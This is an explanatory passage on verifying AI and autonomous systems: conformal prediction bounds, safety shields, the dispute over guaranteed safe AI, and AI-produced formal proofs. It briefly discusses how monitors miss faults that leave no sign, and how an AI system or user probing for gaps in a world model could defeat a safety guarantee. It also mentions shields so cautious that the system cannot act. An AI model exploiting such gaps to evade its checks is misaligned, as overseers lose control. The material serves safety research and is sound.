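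A single miss may be harmless. Suppose the robot collides only if it misses the obstacle three times in a row. If misses are independent, the probability of this in 10,000 steps is about 0.001%. But glare that hides a crate in one image will probably hide it in the next. As an extreme case, suppose the detector works or fails for blocks of 100 steps at a time, and each block fails with probability 0.001. The average miss rate is unchanged, and the probability of at least one miss falls to 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. However, every failure now lasts long enough to cause a collision, so the probability of a collision rises from 0.001% to 9.5%. The engineer therefore has to measure how long errors last as well as their average rate.

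### Calibrated bounds on perception errors

Engineers can measure how far the perception software's estimates are from the truth, even though nobody can model every image a camera might produce. *Conformal prediction* uses these measurements to bound the next error. The engineer collects N examples where the truth is known, sorts the errors from smallest to largest, and takes the one at position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The next error will be no larger than this with probability at least 1 − α. With 99 examples and α = 0.05, for instance, the 95th error is the bound, and it holds with probability at least 95%. The method works for any distribution of errors, provided that the new example is *exchangeable* with the old ones, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. In practice, the new example has to come from the same conditions as the old ones.

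The simplest way to cover a whole run is to divide the permitted 5% among its steps. For a run of 90 steps, this leaves about 0.056% per step, and the formula then needs at least 1,799 calibration runs to give any bound. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) calibrate over whole runs instead of single steps. They also vary the bound with the vehicle's position, because perception is worse in some places than in others.

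*Reachability analysis* then uses the bounds to compute, for each step, a set containing every state the vehicle could be in. If none of these sets includes an unsafe state, the vehicle is safe for the whole run with the chosen confidence. If the bounds are too loose, the sets grow to include states the vehicle would never reach.

Geng and colleagues tested the method on two simulated vehicles. An underpowered car had to climb a hill using blurred images to locate itself, and a one-tenth-scale racing car had to turn a corner using laser distance readings. The table compares their best results with those of an earlier method whose bounds depend on time instead of position. The bounds were meant to contain 95% of runs, and smaller sets are better.

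| Vehicle and type of bound | Total size of the sets | Test runs within the bounds | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| hill car, by position | 4.36 | 95.2% | 256 hours |
| hill car, by time | 5.51 | 94.2% | 48 hours |
| racing car, by position | 2.46 m² | 97.5% | 213 hours |
| racing car, by time | 2.47 m² | 94.6% | 196 hours |

Each vehicle had 2,000 test runs, so chance could explain the figures just below 95%. For the racing car, the sets were almost the same size, but the new method proved a slightly larger distance from the walls (20.95 cm instead of 19.82 cm). The proof covers 50 steps, or five seconds of driving.

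The hill car's perception network had not trained on blurred images, but the calibration runs had the same blur as the test runs. The experiment therefore shows that engineers can bound a network's errors in conditions it did not train for, if they calibrate in those conditions. The 95% guarantee would not hold if conditions changed after calibration, for example if dirt got on the lens. The analysis also assumes that the equations of motion are correct, and the racing car's equations assume that its wheels never slip.

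### Shields that allow for perception errors

A shield can use conformal prediction while the system is running. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025), the perception software outputs a set of possible states instead of its single best guess. The set contains the true state with a chosen probability, and the shield allows an action only if it is safe in every state in the set. If an aircraft might be at the centre of a taxiway or near its left edge, the shield blocks a left turn.

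They tested this with images from a simulated wheeled robot following the centre line of a taxiway. The model had 15 states, combining five positions with three headings, and a model checker calculated the probability of leaving the taxiway or turning too far within 30 steps. The new shield generally made failure less likely than a shield that relied on the best guess. The robot was also more likely to complete its run with 95% sets, but less likely with 99% and 99.5% sets, which were so large that often no action was safe in every state.

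Scarbro and colleagues suggest treating an empty list of permitted actions as an early warning, when the system could stop or call a human operator. They leave what happens after the warning out of their experiments, so they count a robot with no permitted action as stuck.

The paper's proof covers only agents that always know their true state and never get stuck. If the shield allows an action only when the safest continuation has at most a probability λ of failure within its planning horizon, the probability of failure within *n* steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)^*n*. With λ = 0.1 and 30 steps, this bound is 96%, which is almost no guarantee. Scarbro and colleagues leave the proof for agents with imperfect perception to future work. One obstacle is that the calibration images came from a robot placed at random, whereas a shielded robot visits some states more often than others. They propose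 collecting new images with the shield running, recalibrating, and repeating both steps.

A monitor can also check the abstraction itself. The earlier shield for a 100-litre water tank does this by checking whether the level changes faster than the flow limits permit. But suppose the gauge sticks at 50 litres. The abstraction allows a constant level whether the valve is open or closed, so the monitor never raises an alarm. The shield relies on the same gauge, so it lets the agent keep the valve open, and the tank, filling at 2 litres per second, overflows after 25 seconds. Catching this fault requires a second gauge or a statistical test that flags a long run of identical readings.

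### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others proposed extending such proofs to much more powerful AI systems. Their programme, called *guaranteed safe AI*, has three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, including what is uncertain. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in the world model. The proof may establish a limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

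For the refund agent, these components would be the abstraction, the formula and the model checker. "No refund call before an approval" needs only a small model because it is a rule about the agent's own outputs. A rule that an AI system must not help anyone make a dangerous virus needs a larger world model, because the model has to predict the consequences of those outputs.

Andrew Dickson, a critic of the programme, objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while models of the physical world are approximations that give only estimates. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers exhaustively checked the design of its landing computer for errors, but this proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk.

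Dickson argues that the most serious threats from AI are also the hardest to model. To prove that a DNA synthesis machine cannot produce a harmful virus, researchers would have to predict what the virus does inside a human body. In 2022 a leading simulation covered only 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Even with a perfect proof, a buyer could not easily check that their machine matched the one in the proof and had no hidden parts or manufacturing defects.

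Steve Omohundro, who wrote an earlier proposal for provably safe systems with Max Tegmark, replies that nobody is promising to guarantee every property people might want. He claims that if a system ensures a property, a formal proof of this exists and is worth making explicit. He also argues that physicists already know the laws that govern everyday matter, and that engineers have reliable design rules based on those laws and can design new systems to be easy to verify.

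Omohundro bases his claim about proofs on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every structure satisfying a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. The theorem does not help with choosing the axioms. If one axiom limits the flow into the water tank to 2 litres per second, we can prove that the shield prevents an overflow, but an engineer has to measure the flow in the real pipe to check that it stays within the limit. Omohundro is right that writing the axiom down is useful, because the engineer then knows what to measure, though Dickson is also right that the guarantee is only as good as the measurement.

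Supporters of the programme reply that a world model need not be perfect, because the system could watch for signs that the model is wrong and switch to a safe mode. This is a reasonable plan for a tank or a robot, although the stuck gauge shows that some errors leave no sign. The plan is less reassuring if the AI system, or someone using it, is looking for gaps in the model. For example, a detector that normally misses one crate in a thousand may miss every crate that an adversary has painted to match the floor.

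A system can also be so cautious that it does nothing, much like the taxiway robot with 99.5% sets. One supporter accepts that this is the most likely failure and suggests starting with narrower tasks. For example, robots could install solar panels without harming animals and speak to people only from a fixed script. The world model for such tasks could be much smaller than one that has to predict the effects of a virus or a political message.

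### What cheaper proofs change

In 2024 Omohundro expected AI systems to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and hoped that this would make safety proofs practical. Proofs have become much easier to produce since then. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, which is 13 million lines long. Nobody needs to read every line. Kleppmann argues in *Prediction* (2025) that it does not matter if a language model writes nonsense, because a small, trustworthy checking program rejects any invalid proof.

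The same approach now works for ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Claude started from existing *fuzz tests*, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see if it crashes, and proved that the test programs would not crash on any input below a certain size.

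These proofs also depend on a model. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists the conditions, including inputs under 64 MB, a single thread, a fixed memory budget, and models of Linux and the RISC-V processor design. The more widely used x86 design is harder to model and needs separate work. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the security company Zellic believes is the first published proof of a complete Linux program of a common type on x86.

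For software, such models can be very accurate because a processor is built to follow written rules, but mistakes still happen. Gunton describes gaps found after a project had formally verified core parts of SP1 Hypercube, a virtual machine. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes an error in the definitions the proof assumed, which weakened one of the theorems. Claude had proved the stronger version anyway, but the proof checker could not have flagged the error because it only tests whether a theorem follows from its definitions.

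AI systems have been much less reliable at writing the models. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) cites a benchmark on which leading AI systems wrote formal models of existing programs. The models scored nearly 100% for syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the program's code. In one case, researchers asked Claude to model etcd, a database that uses the published Raft algorithm. Claude returned essentially the model from the original Raft paper, which passed every check but described the textbook algorithm instead of etcd itself.

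Tolmach and Klaus recommend *differential fuzzing*, which runs the program and its model on the same generated inputs and compares the results. This finds some errors with little effort, but it does not prove that the two agree. Models of physical systems cannot be checked as easily. Each comparison between a robot and its model requires a real drive, and researchers cannot test a model of a dangerous virus by releasing the virus.

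The recent results therefore support Omohundro's forecast about proofs but do not answer Dickson's main objection. Dickson had already accepted that AI would help with proofs, and thought the difficulty lay in modelling and specification. The gain is still substantial for an agent that acts only through software. A shop could now consider proving that the program checking its refund agent's calls never lets one through without a recorded approval. Such a proof used to take years of expert work. An audit would still have to check whether a manager really gave that approval.
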